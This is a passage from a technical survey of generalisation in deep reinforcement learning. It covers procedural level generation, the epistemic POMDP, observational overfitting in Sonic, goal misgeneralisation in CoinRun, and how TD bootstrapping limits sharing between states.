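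In eight of the games, the Procgen team also trained PPO on a single hard level in which random play almost never finds a reward. PPO earned nothing in 200 million steps. This result is consistent with the curriculum explanation, although the researchers chose those levels for their difficulty. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Agents trained only on a single hard environment failed to learn it, while those that worked up through easier environments succeeded every time in the hardest one, except when the curriculum consisted of just the two hardest.

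### The choice of level generator

Having many training levels is of limited use if they are all alike in some way that matters. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues studied this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), using actor-critic agents in four arcade-style games. They had five hand-made levels for each game and wrote generators that could produce between about $10^8$ and $10^{24}$ different levels, depending on the difficulty setting.

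In Zelda, the player fetches a key and leaves through a door while avoiding or killing enemies. Agents trained on one hand-made level scored 7.0 out of 8 on that level, but did worse than a random policy on three of the other four. Training on four hand-made levels raised the score on the fifth to only 1.9. Agents trained on a newly generated level in every episode did much better on other generated levels, but they could still overfit to a difficulty setting. After 60 million steps at full difficulty, agents scored 3.6 on new levels of that difficulty but only 0.3 on medium ones, slightly below the random policy's 0.4. Another 40 million steps raised the medium score to 3.1.

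Justesen and colleagues also tried an explicit curriculum, in which difficulty ranged from 0 to 1, rising by 0.01 after each win and falling by 0.01 after each loss. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents trained with the curriculum won 57% of new levels generated at full difficulty, while agents trained at full difficulty from the start never won at that difficulty. In Boulderdash, a digging game, agents trained with the curriculum stalled at a difficulty of about 0.2 and ended up performing worse than agents trained on hard levels throughout.

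In Frogs, the agents that won 57% of the generated levels won none of the five hand-made ones. One hand-made level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four resemble some of the generated levels, and the researchers could not fully explain why agents failed on them. In Solarfox, agents trained on generated levels did about as well on hand-made ones. Testing on held-out levels from the same generator can therefore show whether an agent has memorised particular levels, but not whether it relies on patterns specific to that generator.

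Generalisation also depends on how the training levels are chosen. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), agents trained on randomly drawn levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, solved none of twelve hand-designed levels. Agents trained with a method that favours levels where they still have much to gain solved ten of the twelve at least some of the time. Agents trained with another method, which also edits such levels to make new ones, solved eleven.

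### Why randomness helped more in CoinRun than in the mazes

The benefit of added randomness in CoinRun seems to conflict with the maze experiments, in which agents trained with sticky actions and random starts still memorised. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues asked whether randomness prevented memorisation, while Cobbe and colleagues asked whether it improved held-out scores. Randomness can improve held-out scores without preventing memorisation, as it did in the mazes. And when the mazes had random rewards, no remedy could have taught an agent which objects would be valuable in a new level.

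The games also differ in ways that could change the effect of randomness:

| | Mazes | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| View | The whole maze | A window centred on the character |
| Cost of a wrong move | Usually a lost step | Often death |
| Added randomness | Sticky actions, random starts | Random actions, larger entropy bonus |
| Training levels | 10 to 10,000 | 500 |

Zhang and colleagues say an overfitted maze agent learns a "soft" lookup table, which usually still works when a sticky action leaves the agent one square from its intended position. In CoinRun, however, one random move next to a saw can end the episode. A memorised route that passes close to obstacles would often fail during training, which encourages the agent to learn to keep away from them.

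The amount of randomness may matter too. The maze agents already had an entropy bonus, with a coefficient between 0.0001 and 0.05. The standard value in CoinRun was 0.01, and the improvement came from higher values. The two studies also used different learning algorithms and networks, and neither varied the features in the table one at a time, so the explanation based on fatal mistakes remains a guess. A version of the mazes in which touching a bomb ends the episode would test it.

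### A new level as a partially observed problem

Random behaviour can also help an agent that is unsure what to do. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map or look through the window of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, looking through the windows is better unless the robot reads more than 95% of new maps correctly.

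The map shows exactly where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the usual sense. But a limited number of training zoos leaves open many ways of reading maps that all agree on those zoos and disagree on new ones. From the agent's point of view, a new zoo has a hidden property, namely which of these readings is correct. A problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Ghosh and colleagues consider all the environments $M$ that fit the training data $D$, weighted by their probability. The expected return of policy $\pi$ on new levels is then

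$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M|D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

If the prior beliefs about environments are correct, this equals the expected return in a game where each episode uses a random draw from these environments and the agent has to act without knowing which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this game the epistemic POMDP because its partial observability comes only from the agent's lack of knowledge.

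A policy that is optimal in the training levels can do badly in new ones. In a simple example, a maze has two doors, one of them locked, and a pattern on the wall shows which one opens. Trying the locked door gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it was. The episode ends when the agent opens the right door or has tried 20 times. The agent has learned what every pattern in the training mazes means, but in a new maze its best reading of the pattern is correct with probability 0.8. If it always follows that reading, its return is 0 in 80% of new mazes and −20 in the rest, so its expected return is $0.2 \times (-20) = -4$.

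| Policy | Return in training mazes | Expected return in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the pattern | 0 | −4.0 |
| Pick a door at random each time | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Pick the likelier door two times in three | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Try the likelier door, then the other | 0 | −0.2 |

Following the pattern is optimal in training, but in new mazes it does four times as badly as picking doors at random. The agent would have to read more than 95% of new patterns correctly to beat random choice. The last policy is the best in new mazes, but training doesn't favour it over the first because the agent never needs a second try there. The last policy also requires memory, since the maze looks the same after a failed attempt.

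Without memory, the best the agent can do is choose the likelier door with some probability $q$ each time. Ignoring the limit of 20 tries, which hardly matters here, the expected number of failed attempts is

$$0.8\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right) + 0.2\left(\frac{1}{1-q} - 1\right)$$

The minimum is at $q = 2/3$. Ghosh and colleagues show that, in general, the best memoryless policy in this kind of task chooses each option in proportion to the square root of its probability of being correct.

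The same researchers ran a similar experiment with photographs of clothing. The agent had up to 20 guesses at one of ten labels and lost a point for each wrong guess. After training on 10,000 images, a DQN agent that guessed wrong on a new image repeated that guess until it had none left. Two modified agents matched the DQN agent on the training images and did better on new ones. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

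More training levels rule out more of the possible environments, so an agent gains less from hedging. With few levels, an agent that doesn't hedge can do badly on new ones. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on 50 levels of Procgen's Maze, its return on held-out levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. The agent in Zhang and colleagues' study that hovered in a corner of a new maze until time ran out may also have failed to hedge, like an agent that keeps trying a locked door.

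An agent that acts randomly at the same rate everywhere can do much worse than one that acts randomly only where it helps. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a branching path whose goal lies at either the far left or the far right. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first junction and then keeps turning the same way, so it succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at every later junction. Its success rate drops to 19% with 10 junctions and to about 0.3% with 50. The benefit of a given amount of noise therefore depends on the game, which may be another reason the CoinRun and maze results differ.

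Their own method, LEEP, estimates where the agent should be unsure. It trains four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescales the results to sum to 1. It therefore commits to an action where the four agree on it and spreads probability across several where they disagree. A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combination. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on held-out levels in three of four Procgen games, which the researchers had chosen for their large generalisation gaps, and matched it in the fourth. With 50 Maze levels, LEEP avoided PPO's decline.

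### Exploring more of each level

Hedging is a less convincing explanation for the CoinRun results, because an agent that dies gets no second try. The random actions may instead have helped during training by taking the agent to parts of each level it would otherwise have missed.

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, use a cross-shaped grid to explain how exploring the training levels more fully could improve generalisation. The goal is in the centre, and each of four training levels has its own starting position and background colour. An agent that always takes the shortest route sees each colour with only one correct move. It can learn to choose its move by colour instead of position, which fails when the background is white. If it explores each level fully, it sees every position against every colour, so colour no longer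 predicts the correct move.

More exploration can make a TD agent's value estimates less accurate on average. Weltevrede and colleagues found this when they added random moves to the training data of a DQN agent in Four Rooms, a small navigation task, although the training return hardly changed and the held-out return rose slightly. In rarely visited states, the TD target can depend on estimates for actions that the agent has never tried. Their method, Explore-Go, therefore begins each episode with a period of pure exploration and then lets the agent play normally from wherever it ends up. This improved held-out returns and reduced value errors in Four Rooms, and it also helped in several other tasks, with both TD and policy-gradient methods. The researchers acknowledge that these results do not fully separate the effect of wider exploration from that of more accurate values. An earlier paper,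 *Explore-Go* (2024), reports that the method improved generalisation in some environments but not in others.

Explore-Go resembles the random starts in the mazes, which raised returns on held-out levels only a little. Exploring a level more thoroughly can break a misleading link between colour and action, but the agent still sees only the layouts in its training set.

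## Which parts of an observation an agent relies on

A low score on held-out levels shows that an agent has failed to generalise, but not which part of the image misled it. In the cross-shaped grid of Weltevrede and colleagues, it was the background colour. Video games contain many more such cues. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied how agents respond to cues that predict reward in the training levels but not in new ones.

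### The timer in Sonic

Their example comes from Sonic the Hedgehog, where the character runs to the right through a level. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding horizontal progress, until the return reached 5,000, and then tested them on 11 new levels. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner and background objects such as clouds, both of which are correlated with progress. The clouds slide backwards as the character moves forwards, and because the game is deterministic, the timer is a good guide to how far the character has got.

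When Song and colleagues showed an agent only the scoreboard, which contains the timer, it still reached a training return of 5,000. Such an agent resembles the Brute, with its moves indexed by the timer. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average held-out return rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for the Nature network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The timer therefore did some harm, but removing it raised the held-out return by only about 10%.

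### The same game behind different images

To isolate this effect, Song and colleagues kept the game itself the same in every level and varied only how it looked. In level $i$, the agent observes the state $s$ as

$$\phi_i(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_i(s)\big)$$

The function $f$ produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function $g_i$ produces details specific to level $i$, such as the background, and $h$ combines the two into one observation. In the synthetic tasks, the outputs of $f$ and $g_i$ each contain enough information to choose the right action, so an agent can succeed in training by using either. In a new level, only the features from $f$ keep their meaning. Observational overfitting is the loss of return that results from relying on the details from $g_i$.

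A one-step linear version of the problem can be solved exactly. The agent should choose the action that cancels the state, and its policy is a matrix of weights applied to the observation. With $m$ training levels whose details don't overlap, the solution with the smallest weights gives the shared features a weight of $m/(m+1)$ and each level's own details a weight of $1/(m+1)$. In a training level these add up to 1, so the action is perfect. In a new level the level-specific weights contribute only noise, and the useful part of the response has $m/(m+1)$ of its full strength, which is 50% after training on one level, 91% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

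Gradient descent finds this solution if all weights start at zero. If they start at random values, it also leaves unchanged any weights that have no effect in the training levels, and these add more noise in a new level. So even a very simple learner relies partly on every cue that works in training.

### What extra parameters did

Song and colleagues next used a longer control problem with linear dynamics, in which the irrelevant part of the observation had 1,000 dimensions by default. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions. They then replaced the policy's single weight matrix with a stack of matrices. This added parameters but didn't make the policy more expressive, because one matrix can represent anything a stack of linear layers can. The generalisation gap still shrank, and so did the overall size of the weights. Song and colleagues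 attribute this to implicit regularisation, meaning that training itself favours simpler solutions without an explicit penalty.

With non-linear networks and ten training levels, the benefit of extra depth or width depended on the task and the activation function. Adding tanh layers helped in CartPole and widening ReLU layers helped in Swimmer, but deep tanh networks trained poorly in HalfCheetah.

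They also ran a memorisation test, in which the agent sees only the output of $g_i$, as an image. No policy can generalise to new levels from that, so a high training return requires storing how each level encodes the state:

| Network | Parameters | Memorised | Failed to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 600,000 | 30 levels | 50 levels |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 levels | 5 levels |
| Larger IMPALA | 823,000 | – | 2 levels |

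The network with the most parameters memorised least, unlike in the mazes with random rewards, where the larger convolutional networks had memorised most. Song and colleagues attribute the lower memorisation to the residual blocks in the IMPALA networks. The three networks differ more in design than in size, so the table is weak evidence about the effect of size. A network may also fail this test simply because it is hard to train on such images.

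In CoinRun, larger fully connected networks scored better with an unlimited supply of levels. Agents can hardly memorise levels in that setting, so the improvement may reflect better learning in general. With 100 training levels, large networks designed for image recognition scored between 3.0 and 6.5 out of 10 on new levels, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5.

Song and colleagues conclude that observational overfitting is a key component of overfitting in reinforcement learning, that over-parameterisation can improve generalisation in this setting, and that existing theoretical bounds from supervised learning don't explain why. Zhang and colleagues had found no such pattern in their mazes, so Song and colleagues suggest that the effect "may exist primarily for observational overfitting cases". They leave open whether it occurs in methods such as Q-learning,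 the family that includes DQN.

### Changing the game's hidden state

Another way to find out what an agent relies on is to change the game itself. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along a grid of lines and earns a reward the first time they cross each segment. Touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. The researchers built a copy called Intervenidar that gives access to the game's internal variables, such as the enemies' positions and which of the 88 segments the player has already filled.

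They trained an improved version of DQN on the ordinary game, which always starts the same way, and then made one small change before play began. The agent could never have met the resulting states in training. To check that the altered games were still playable, they also trained a separate agent on each kind of change:

| Change | Return of an agent trained with the change, as a share of the ordinary return |
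|---|---|
| Add one line segment | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill one to four segments in advance | 77% |
| Start the player on a random free tile | 90% |

In the example that Witty and colleagues highlight, filling a single segment in advance cut the original agent's return by an order of magnitude, although it left less of the board to complete. Filled segments and new starting positions were the most damaging changes. Under these changes, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without crossing a single segment. Agents trained under those two conditions did nearly as well as in the ordinary game, so added difficulty can't explain the failure. The 14% for removed enemies is a poor basis for comparison, because fewer enemies should make the game easier and the agent behind that figure probably trained badly.

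The original agent also overestimated the value of every kind of unfamiliar state, while its errors in the ordinary game were small and centred on zero. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled the return under all the changes. Halving the fully connected layers also helped. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, but the two studies test different kinds of generalisation, because Witty and colleagues used Q-learning and a single training level, and changed parts of the game that matter to play.

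*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to the original Atari games by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. Most of the changes make a game easier. In Freeway, for instance, one change stops all the cars the player has to dodge. Across 17 games, the average score fell for every type of agent tested, although IMPALA agents stayed above human level on average. Human players kept up their scores in many of the variations.

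Their example from Pong also shows the limits of saliency maps. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height approximates the ball's. Maps for a trained agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests sensible play, but the agent was using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. The agent's performance dropped when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. For the same reason, the scoreboard experiments in Sonic are better evidence than the maps that prompted them.

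### Three kinds of failure

Low held-out returns can come from at least three things an agent might have learned:

| What the agent learned | Example | What happens in a new level |
|---|---|---|
| Facts or moves stored for each level | Which diamonds are harmful in each maze with random rewards | The stored facts don't apply |
| A response to an irrelevant feature | Choosing moves by the timer in Sonic | The feature prompts the wrong moves |
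| A transferable skill that serves the wrong goal | Running to the end of the level in CoinRun | The agent plays well but misses the coin |

These kinds can overlap, because an agent that stores moves for each level must recognise the level from something in the image, which may well be an irrelevant detail. The last kind is easier to tell apart because the agent remains competent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call it goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

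One method compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is heading for some goal or that it follows fixed reactions to what is in front of it. The method was tested on paths generated by simple scripts in a small grid world. When a script headed for the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. When a script knew only one memorised route and wandered at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The method needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

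### Moving the coin

In CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the right earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

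An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident, so the raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran straight past coins.

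Langosco and colleagues then tested what the agent was pursuing instead of the coin. The coin is usually next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the network that estimates values, had learned a different substitute for the coin. It gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

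Other experiments produced similar failures:

- Agents trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. After training with twice as many chests as keys, it went out of its way to collect all the keys even when there were twice as many keys as chests.

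### How training history shapes the goal

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether such preferences can be predicted. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some agents further with a different object. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, and they trained 190 more with a distracting second object in the maze. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

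The preferences were surprisingly consistent. With one score per object, scores fitted to an agent's choices in some of the pairs predicted its choices in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the yellow gem experiment, but this depended on the particular features. For example, an agent trained on red crosses mainly preferred crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mainly preferred red.

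Features of the first-stage goal also kept much of their value after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the shared feature gained further value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the current goal's total until it reaches a fixed target.

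Suppose the target is 2, and all feature values start at zero and change equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the agent first trains on a red diamond, red and diamond each reach 1. A red cross then starts with a value of 1, so only 1 remains to be learned. Training on it raises red to 1.5 and cross to 0.5, while diamond stays at 1.

The full model allows some features to be learned faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. Its prediction error on agents with two stages of training was 0.185 when it was fitted only to agents with one stage, compared with 0.378 for a uniform guess. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model when both were fitted to all the data, so order explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random seed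 and used one network design and one algorithm.

### Which kind of variety helps

The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels, far more than were needed to close the generalisation gap in the standard game. The levels varied in layout, obstacles and background, so memorised routes and background details were useless for choosing actions. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so training rewarded moving right as much as going to the coin.

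Extending the linear example of Song and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose the agent should output 1 in every level and can use three kinds of input: the real feature, a substitute that normally accompanies it, and a detail unique to each level. In some training levels the substitute is missing. The smallest weights that fit all the training levels are:

| Training levels | Levels without the substitute | Weight on the real feature | Weight on the substitute |
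|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Increasing the number of levels from 10 to 100,000 removes almost all the weight on details unique to a level, but none of the weight on the substitute. With many levels, the weight on the substitute is close to $1/(k+2)$, where $k$ is the number of levels without it. The learner partly memorises these levels as exceptions if there are only two, but with 2,000, relying on the real feature takes much smaller weights than memorising them.

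The same condition applies to irrelevant features such as those in Sonic. Training on more levels will discourage an agent from using the timer if the right move at a given time differs between levels. It may do little to discourage the agent from using the clouds, because they slide backwards whenever the character advances in every level. Blacking out part of the screen can directly prevent the agent from using such a feature, but the experimenter has to know which part to cover.

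Real agents showed a similar pattern when the coin moved. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, and that more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the original failure, then found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere.

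The agent's reliance on location was harder to remove in the mazes with cheese. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around the upper right corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Enlarging the region weakened the link between the corner and the cheese, but heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese in every training maze.

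## Why value learning generalises weakly between states

Most of the agents in the experiments so far learned by policy gradient, and Song and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to Q-learning. The learning rule could matter because an update for one state also changes the network's output for others. An agent can do well in an unfamiliar state only if updates for other states have moved its output for that state in the right direction. In several experiments, updates to networks trained by TD learning barely changed their output for other states.

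### Interference between two states

Suppose a network with parameters $\theta$ estimates the value $V_\theta(x)$ of each state $x$. The interference between states $x$ and $y$ is the inner product of two gradients:

$$\bar\rho_{x,y} = \nabla_\theta V_\theta(x)^\top\, \nabla_\theta V_\theta(y)$$

Let $\delta_x$ be the error at $x$, meaning the target minus the estimate. A small gradient step at $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the estimate at $y$ by about

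$$\Delta V(y) \approx \eta\,\delta_x\,\bar\rho_{x,y}$$

The change helps if it has the same sign as the error at $y$ and hurts otherwise. Interference in this sense can therefore be good or bad, although some researchers use the word only for the harmful kind.

In a lookup table, each state has a parameter of its own. An update changes one entry and leaves the entries for similar states as they were, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. With two states, $V(x) = u_x$ and $V(y) = u_y$, so the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the interference is zero. Now add a feature that both states share, with weight $w$, so that $V(x) = w + u_x$ and $V(y) = w + u_y$. The gradients become $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1)$, and the interference is 1. If all parameters start at zero, the target for $x$ is 1 and $\eta = 0.25$, one update at $x$ has these effects:

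| | $V(x)$ | $V(y)$ | Size of error at $y$ if its true value is 1 | Size of error at $y$ if its true value is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup table | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared feature | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

If $y$ belongs to a held-out level, the agent never trains on it, so the lookup table's estimate of its value stays at zero. With the shared feature, training on other states can change this estimate, making it either more or less accurate.

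### Interference under TD and supervised learning

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) compared how interference relates to generalisation under different learning rules, using photographs of house numbers and the CIFAR-10 images. Some networks learned to classify whole images by supervised learning. Others controlled an agent that uncovered an image piece by piece and tried to name its class, as in Zhang, Ballas and Pineau's experiment with handwritten digits. An episode ended when the agent named the right class or after 20 steps. The agents learned either by a variant of DQN or by REINFORCE, which uses no value estimates. The training sets ranged from 20 to 50,000 images, and the networks varied in width and depth.

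Among DQN networks trained on the same, sufficiently large number of images, those with lower interference tended to have a larger generalisation gap, whereas in classification they tended to have a smaller one. The REINFORCE agents mostly showed no strong relationship between interference and the gap.

Pooling all training-set sizes weakens the result. The correlation between interference and the gap is then above 0.9 for classification, but for DQN it is negative and too small to show a clear trend. Networks trained to predict continuous quantities, such as house prices, behaved somewhat like the DQN networks, so part of the contrast may come from predicting numbers instead of classes. The correlations also do not show whether low interference causes poor generalisation.

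In a second experiment, Bengio and colleagues recorded a well-trained agent playing three Atari games and trained new networks on the recordings, so that every learning rule used the same data. After each update for one moment of play, they measured how the TD loss changed at moments up to 30 steps earlier or later. When the training targets came from the well-trained agent's values or from the observed returns, an update also reduced the loss at neighbouring moments, especially those within ten steps. When the network used its own estimates as targets, as in Q-learning, this reduction was less than a tenth as large and faded sooner. With two of the four optimisers, updates of this kind slightly increased the loss at neighbouring moments.

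TD($\lambda$) provides intermediate cases. Let $G_t^{(n)}$ be a target that uses $n$ real rewards before the network's estimate, so that $n = 1$ gives the ordinary TD rule, also called TD(0). TD($\lambda$) takes a weighted average:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}G_t^{(n)}$$

TD($\lambda$) is TD(0) when $\lambda = 0$, and approaches ordinary regression on the observed return as $\lambda$ approaches 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, as $\lambda$ rose, the gradients of states close together in time became more alike, and an update on one state reduced the loss on nearby states by more. This suggests that bootstrapping, the use of the network's own estimates as targets, weakens generalisation, because raising $\lambda$ makes the targets depend less on those estimates.

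### Why bootstrapping may reduce sharing

Bengio and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with two sequences of value estimates along a path with no rewards and $\gamma = 1$, so that the target for each state is simply the next estimate:

| Estimates along the path | TD errors |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 |

Neighbouring states in a game look alike, so a network tends to move their values together. This helps when their TD errors have the same sign, as in the first row, because raising one estimate also moves its neighbours in the right direction. In the second row, the errors are the same size, but half the neighbours should go down, so raising them all makes those estimates worse. If the TD errors of neighbouring states keep disagreeing in sign, training pushes the network towards treating the states separately.

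DQN networks learning Ms. Pac-Man earned much lower rewards when they had both high interference and TD errors that often changed sign over five-step windows. A much smaller learning rate reduced the problem but required many more updates. In ordinary regression, such conflicts may disappear as the network fits its fixed targets, but in TD learning each update can create new conflicts. The researchers say a full explanation "remains elusive".

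### Which parts of the values TD learns first

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) offers a related explanation, based on the order in which TD learns different parts of the value function. The matrix $P^\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under a fixed policy. Multiplying a set of values by $P^\pi$ replaces each state's value with the average value of its successors. For certain patterns of values, called eigenvectors, this only multiplies the pattern by a constant $\lambda_i$, the eigenvalue (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in TD($\lambda$)). A pattern with $\lambda_i = 1$ stays the same, and one with $\lambda_i = -1$ flips its sign at every step. Lyle and colleagues call a pattern smooth if each state's value is close to the average value of its successors.

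Write $\alpha_i(t)$ for the amount of pattern $i$ in the estimates after training time $t$, and $\alpha_i^\pi$ for the amount in the true values. For a lookup table trained by TD in very small steps,

$$\alpha_i(t) - \alpha_i^\pi = e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda_i)}\,\big(\alpha_i(0) - \alpha_i^\pi\big)$$

Monte Carlo learning, which regresses on the full return, shrinks every part of the error by the same factor $e^{-t}$. Under TD with $\gamma = 0.99$, the error shrinks at a rate of 0.01 if it is the same in every state and 1.99 if it changes sign at every step.

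A two-state example shows how large the effect can be. An agent alternates between states A and B and earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves A. The true values are 50.25 for A and 49.75 for B. Starting from zero, the estimates at $t = 1$ are:

| | True value | TD | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B | 50.00 | 0.50 | 31.61 |
| A minus B | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

At $t = 1$, TD has learned 86% of the small difference between the values of A and B, but only 1% of their average. Its estimate for A is therefore two and a half times its estimate for B, although the true values differ by only 1%. TD doesn't learn 86% of the average until $t = 199$.

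Neural networks generalise most easily when similar states have similar values, but early TD targets exaggerate the differences between neighbouring states. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network trained on such targets develops features that keep states apart, and that these features persist after the targets become smoother. In their experiments, networks trained first on rapidly varying targets and then on a real value function interpolated badly between the training states. Their mathematical analysis applies only to a lookup table and a fixed policy, so the argument about networks depends more on experiments.

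### Measuring how much an update is shared

To test the argument on trained agents, Lyle and colleagues sampled a set of states, updated the network on state $i$ alone, and recorded the change in its value at every state $j$:

$$A_{i,j} = V_{\theta_i}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters after the update. For a lookup table, only the diagonal of this matrix is nonzero, so its rank equals the number of states. For a network with a single parameter, the rank is 1. They defined the update rank as the number of singular values larger than a tenth of the largest, which discards negligible effects. A high update rank means the network changes each state's value almost independently.

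In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of DQN networks started low but had risen considerably after 5 million frames. Their updates came to resemble those of a lookup table, and the networks generalised less between states than freshly initialised ones. Without rewards, the update rank stayed low. The theory predicts this, but a low rank doesn't show that an agent has learned anything useful, and training without rewards can also cause capacity loss.

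Lyle and colleagues then compared PPO, whose policy and value estimate share most of a network, with a method that gives them separate networks. They trained on 10 levels of each Procgen game. Early in training, the separate value network had the highest update rank and the policies had the lowest. In several games, including BigFish and Heist, the policy's early update rank was much lower when it had its own network. In some games, the policies' update rank later exceeded the value network's.

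The comparison between policies and value networks is imperfect. For policies, the matrix records the size of each change but not its sign, which may lower the measured rank. The paper that introduced the separate-network method defines its value target as the full observed return, without bootstrapping, so the value network's high rank may partly reflect the level of detail in the values themselves.

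If early TD targets do lasting damage to a network, a new network trained only to copy the finished agent, which is called distillation, should avoid it. In Atari, new networks that copied a DQN agent's actions matched or nearly matched its score in three of four games, and small random changes to the image altered their actions less often than the DQN agent's. In Procgen, networks that copied a PPO policy had a generalisation gap no larger than the original's, and their held-out returns improved significantly in BigFish, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber. Distillation both removes the TD updates and replaces moving targets with fixed ones, so these results don't show which change is responsible for the improvements.

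### Level-specific values in a shared network

Values can also depend on facts about a level that don't affect the best action. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from Ninja, a Procgen platform game with a reward of 10 at the end of each level. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of objects against different backgrounds, and in both the agent should move right. A PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in the experiments, the starting values are about 9.76 and 9.51. The agent sees only part of the level, so the opening image doesn't show how long the level is. To predict both values correctly, the network has to recognise the level by something like its background.

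When the policy and value estimate share a network, the policy can also use the features that identify the level and may come to rely on them, as agents in Sonic relied on the timer. In the Ninja level that Raileanu and Fergus examined, the value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line as the agent approached the goal, as if the network could predict how many steps remained, while those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. Across agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels, those with less accurate value estimates did better on held-out levels. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because adding levels makes values harder to memorise and also improves generalisation for other reasons.

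The obvious remedy is to use two networks, but earlier experiments had found that plain separation made training much worse. The policy gradient is noisy, and the policy network had relied on the value loss to learn useful features. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the policy network to predict the advantage as well, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

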